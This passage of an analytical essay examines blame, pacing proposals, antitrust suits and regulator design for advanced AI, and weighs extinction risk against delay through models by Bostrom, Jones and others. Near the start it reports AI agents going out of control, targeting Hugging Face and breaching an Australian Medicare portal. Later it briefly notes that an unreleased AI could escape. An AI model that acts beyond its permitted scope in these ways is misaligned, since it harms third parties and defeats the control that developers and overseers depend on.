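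### Blame for what AI agents did

The cases of harmful release had clearer victims. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went out of control and targeted the AI company Hugging Face. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, later signed an open letter about AI-enabled hacking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). They urged leaders to make defence an immediate priority and fix existing weaknesses. That advice gives potential victims part of the job of preventing harm from AI.

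Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". As with the self-driving car company Cruise, it is hard to separate blame for the harm from blame for how long it took the authorities to find out.

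In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena forces a company to hand over evidence that could lead to a finding that it broke the law. No official who held back a model in 2026 is known to have faced anything comparable.

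The non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They do not need to identify a victim, because their complaint is about the risk of a future disaster. The statement shows that people can be blamed before any harm has happened, though it directly threatens only the company's reputation.

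Neither kind of blame seems to have deterred Anthropic's investors. Kahn had suggested in June that the export controls could make them less eager to buy shares. When the company went public the day after the November statement, its shares rose 17 percent, the Associated Press reported. The price might have been higher without the controversies.

In all of these cases, critics blamed the developers rather than officials who had failed to stop them. An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug shares responsibility with its maker because the law requires the official's permission. An American official who did nothing about GPT-5.6 could say that the law did not require action. The fear of blame that critics attribute to the FDA may therefore depend partly on having an approval system, and a new AI regulator could develop the same fear once it has its powers.

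### The argument over pacing

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators the same level of access to its systems as its own employees have, permanently.

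In November Amodei proposed a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The waits alone would provide the extra year he wants only after about four of 90 days or six of 60 days. The delay would be shorter if the developer could do other useful work in the meantime. Most of the slowdown would then have to come from other parts of the plan, such as a government power to block risky training.

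David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He had made the same charge against Anthropic before. The charge is plausible for some of the plan, since a rich company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a new one. It is less convincing for the wait, which would first affect the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up.

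Trump himself made the opposite objection. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him as saying that strong regulation would drive the AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and wondering why their leaders wanted it. Rules that ruined the leading companies would hardly protect them from competitors. Someone who held both objections would have to say that the leaders expect weak rules or have misjudged their own interests.

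The main argument against pacing concerns China. Trump says the United States is ahead and should stay there. Amodei also writes that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, so the two disagree mainly about whether America can slow down without losing its lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that each country will slow down only if it believes the other will too. This makes a pause by one country less useful, but it also gives both countries a reason to negotiate, as Strand suggests when he compares AI with the nuclear arms race.

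Opposition also came from business, in Kumar's (2026) opinion essay for *Time*, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

### A lawsuit over slowing down together

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

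These four are the only named people in the 2026 cases who said that delay would harm them. They allege that slower progress would harm them financially by making their subscriptions worth less than they would have been with competition. They do not claim that anyone will die waiting for a better model. Subscribers can also cancel, while patients waiting for a drug often have no alternative.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, but they object to rivals agreeing to slow down together. Their complaint cites a statement, signed by senior employees of AI companies in July, that competition put developers under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If so, the plaintiffs would allow only the kind of pause that companies are least likely to choose.

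The plaintiffs reply that private agreements are a bad way to make AI safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies controlled its safety through deals among themselves. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety, while Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one to begin. Congress may not grant a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition, which gives legislators a reason to oppose a joint pause even if they think AI is dangerous.

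The suit changes the companies' incentives whatever the court decides. If the threat of a lawsuit raises the sanction for a harmful pause from 1 to 1.5 in the previous section's example, the company's release threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and companies would release slightly riskier models. But the threat applies only to pauses that companies agree on, so a company that feared such lawsuits could still pause on its own.

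### What happens when a regulator misses a deadline

By December members of Congress had made three main proposals for a federal AI regulator, none of which had become law. The publication Transformer reported that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

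If a developer needs approval to release a model, a regulator's deadline helps only when missing it has consequences. Judges refused to enforce the FDA's deadline when Barr Laboratories sued. A rule that treated a regulator's silence as approval, as the 1938 drug law did, would protect AI developers from endless review, but an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through.

A regulator that can only block a release has the opposite problem, because the model goes on sale if the regulator misses the deadline. The regulator would need enough time and access to test the model before then. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days could provide both, and would end on a known date if the law let the developer release the model unless the regulator objected. The regulator would then have to issue an order to extend the delay, and the public would know which official had signed it.

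## Whether unequal stakes justify unequal blame

People may be right to blame a regulator or a company more for releasing a dangerous AI model than for holding back a good one. Unequal blame distorts decisions only when it is out of proportion to the harms, and releasing the most advanced AI could cause human extinction. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. But if the same technology could cure most diseases, delaying it would also be deadly. Several philosophers and economists have tried to weigh the two dangers.

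### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. His calculation covers only people who are already alive.

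On average, people now alive have about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Compared with never launching, launching at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) · 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 percent. Irving's 50 percent is an acceptable risk on the first assumption and much too high on the second.

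The two cases also call for opposite patterns of blame. In the first, each person loses 40 years of life if a launch is fatal and 1,360 if a safe superintelligence is never launched. An official should then face 34 times as much blame for never launching a safe system as for a fatal launch. In the second, a safe superintelligence would add only 20 years, so a fatal launch does twice as much harm as never launching and deserves twice the blame.

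### How long to wait

A developer can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. In Bostrom's model the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the best moment to launch is when it reaches

(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*).

Here *m* is a person's chance of dying in a year without superintelligence (1/40), *n* is the same chance after a successful launch (1/1400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, *r* is about 0.051, and the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The table applies the formula to other cases.

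| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast.

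The results change considerably if people care less about the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. The best choice in the table is to launch at once, but if people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Bostrom writes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but the 29-year wait comes from a 3 percent rate, which he calls medium.

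People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom's estimate of this preference, taken from health economics, would by itself lower the 97 percent limit only to 93 percent. A much stronger preference, with a curvature of 0.8 instead of his 0.26, would lower it to 51 percent.

The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. Its formula turns an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5 percent chance of dying every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The true rate is lower because most people are fairly young, and it will rise as they age. The exaggeration doesn't change the 97 percent limit, but it greatly shortens the best delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each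 year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months, while realistic death rates give about ten years.

Even that is an average over people with very different interests. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, and loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old might have a 5 percent chance of dying in that year. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch.

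### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the system from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He guesses that very rapid progress would last for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which the easier problems would run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He also finds that building the system faster can be worthwhile because this productive period then starts sooner.

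A pause also leaves time for tests. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone fails each test 20 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent chance fails 10 percent of the time. If a developer thinks it is equally likely to have either system, passing one test raises the probability that it has the safer one only from 50 to 53 percent. A test is much better at separating a 10 percent risk from an 80 percent risk, because a pass then raises that probability from 50 to 82 percent. The developer should therefore decide in advance how the results will affect the launch, instead of fixing a date.

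This plan assumes that most of the danger begins with deployment. An unreleased AI could still escape or, as Carpenter and Ezell warn, be stolen. The developer also needs a long enough lead to pause, but Bostrom estimates that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* lists four common reasons for pausing later and finds all of them questionable:

- More advanced AI would be more useful for safety research during the pause.
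- The public will tolerate only a few months of pausing, so society should save them.
- If a pause came and no danger appeared, a backlash could make later safety work harder.
- Current models are not yet dangerous.

The first argument is close to Bostrom's own, and it is strong only if developers can recognise the last safe moment and stop there. The backlash is another example of the problem of missing credit.

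### Killing some people so that others live longer

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader considered a launch that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. It would pass Bostrom's simple test because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would call it monstrous. The reader added that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the survivors of the first launch could have descendants.

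Bostrom replied that the simple test shows when life expectancy would rise, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that killing part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. This second point depends on the distinction between acts and omissions, which might excuse a government that fails to stop a launch but is a weaker excuse for the company that carries it out.

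The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom largely replaces what people want with an estimate of how long and how well they would live. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. This leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, cares about people not yet born.

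Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. But the people who would die while the world waited might not have consented to the delay either. His rule treats not launching as the default and requires consent only for a launch. That is easier to defend if a launch might kill everyone than if it might kill a few, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to object or change course.

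### Counting people not yet born

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion by counting future people. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, so every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. Even if people could use the stars for only one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose just 1 percent of the total. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

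In the 2026 model, each percentage point of risk reduces life expectancy by 14 years, and each year's delay of a nearly safe superintelligence reduces it by about 34. Lowering the risk by one point therefore offsets about five months of delay. With the actual death rate, it offsets nearly a year and a half. The 90-day wait that Dario Amodei has proposed would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.2 points.

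The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. They differ in whose lives they count, and that difference matters more than any of the disputed numbers in the 2026 model.

Counting future people equally with those now alive greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk from launching superintelligence, even if humanity never settles other galaxies. Suppose that, without superintelligence, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next million years, and that a successful launch would not affect the later generations. The limit then falls from 97 percent to about 0.1 percent. If humanity had only a thousand years left, future people would count for about as much as the longer lives that existing people could gain from superintelligence, and the limit would be about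 50 percent.

A person could give future generations much less weight than this and still want to wait. The reader who raised the 97 percent example also asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people following Bostrom's formula would wait nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent, with a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they accepted 697 years instead, they could wait 22 years and halve the risk to 16 percent.

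Waiting is risky even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because a war or an engineered disease could destroy civilisation in the meantime. In a 2021 model that Bostrom summarises, Binder finds that the best time to launch AI is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of survival by no more than these other dangers would lower it. If the other dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be 29 years.

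### Wealth instead of longer lives

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

Jones values a year of life today at about six times what a person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods. They should stop taking the risk when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is ten. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

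| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds equal welfare) | 40 | 33% | 55-fold |
| Faster (curvature of 2) | 4.5 | 4% | 57% |
| Faster still (curvature of 3) | 2.4 | 2% | 27% |

Economists disagree about which row best describes people, and the first row allows about eight times as much risk as the second. In the second row, welfare can rise at most one-sixth above its present level, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

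Longer lives, unlike additional goods, do not become less valuable as people get richer. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and did nothing else, a person who valued every year equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces deaths. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

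Growth can also affect the risk itself. In earlier work Jones argued that rich societies may want slower growth because they care more about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea to argue for faster growth. In his 2020 model, humanity can already build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

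In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that can spread to some industries before others. The technology makes industries more productive, but people might misuse it, and an industry that has come to depend on it may be unable to stop using it. Society learns over time how serious the danger is. Acemoglu and Lensman find that industries should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more harm once an industry cannot abandon it.

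They also find that companies adopt it too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. A single tax on its use would help, but misuse would do more harm in some industries than in others, so some may need stricter limits. Their model covers damage that leaves society able to respond, so it fits hacking or fraud better than extinction.

These calculations imply very different ratios of fair blame. The table compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it.

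| What is at stake | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Fair blame for harmful release, relative to harmful delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, who could live 1,400 years | 97% | 1 to 34 |
| The same, if extra years quickly lose value | 51% | About equal |
| Existing people, who could live 60 years | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| Unlimited wealth but no longer lives (Jones, curvature of 2) | 14% | 6 to 1 |
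| Existing people and a million years of later generations | 0.1% | 900 to 1 |

The selfish official described earlier, who expected eight times as much blame for a harmful release as for a harmful delay, would be too cautious in the first four cases and far too reckless in the last. The ratios would also change if the choice were between launching now and launching next year. At actual death rates, delaying a safe superintelligence by a year reduces each person's life expectancy by about 10 years, compared with 1,360 for a permanent ban, so the delay deserves much less blame.

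### Whether a pause can be undone

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She expects most badly designed rules to slow AI down by accident, and thinks society could correct this later. She compares worrying that AI would never start again to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think.

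Economists have a more general version of this argument. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a further disadvantage when people expect to learn more later. Once a town floods a valley for a dam, it can't reverse the decision, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year.

Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of being good, with a benefit of 10, and a 10 percent chance of doing irreversible harm of 80. Releasing it now has an expected value of 9 − 8 = 1, so it passes society's release threshold. But if waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth and reveal whether the AI is good, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the year would reveal nothing, releasing the AI afterwards has an expected value of only 0.1, down from 1.

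The argument for waiting therefore depends on learning something during the pause. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's patient learned by trying the new treatment, but nobody could learn from a launch that killed everyone. Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. Grace's argument is strongest when we weigh human extinction against a late start, and weaker when we weigh the deaths of particular people now against a somewhat smaller risk.

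wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies that a pause might be hard to end. On this account, AI progress depends on steady improvement in chips and, in the short run, on a huge flow of investment. Investors who lost confidence during a pause might not return, leaving only the slower improvement in chips. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

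An investment slump would slow AI down but not necessarily stop it forever. Chips would keep getting better and cheaper, and later investors would have the same reasons to want the technology. Political bans may be more durable. Many countries have prohibited human cloning and the editing of inherited genes for decades, with no sign of ending the bans. But those bans are easy to keep because few people want what they forbid, and a ban on an AI that could cure ageing would have many more opponents.

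Bostrom describes how a temporary delay could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should. People may put off a launch each time the date arrives. Or the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so may their successors. The reader with the 97 percent example thought Bostrom's own model would also delay indefinitely, by recommending the same delay again every year. But it wouldn't if safety research continued, because the actual risk would fall towards the level at which the developer should launch. That level stays the same from year to year, so the remaining wait would get shorter.

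Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it gains and how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 percent. If only existing people count and they die at about today's rate, launching superintelligence now gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and pausing gives about 1,237. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 10 percent. For someone who cares about later generations and thinks they would live just as well without superintelligence, even a pause that was sure to become permanent would be better than launching at a 20 percent risk. If their lives would be worth only half as much without it, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below a third.

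A permanent halt matters even to people who count future generations. In 2003 Bostrom defined an existential risk to include anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so giving up superintelligence forever could qualify. Grace can accept that definition, because she also thinks a very long halt is unlikely.

How easily a pause could be undone also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks an international ban would be especially likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement everywhere would leave no place for AI development to continue. A single government's ban is easier to escape, but work might move to less careful countries or to the military. If a leading company pauses by itself, the pause might be too short, because it loses its effect once a competitor catches up, whether or not anyone has made the AI safe by then.
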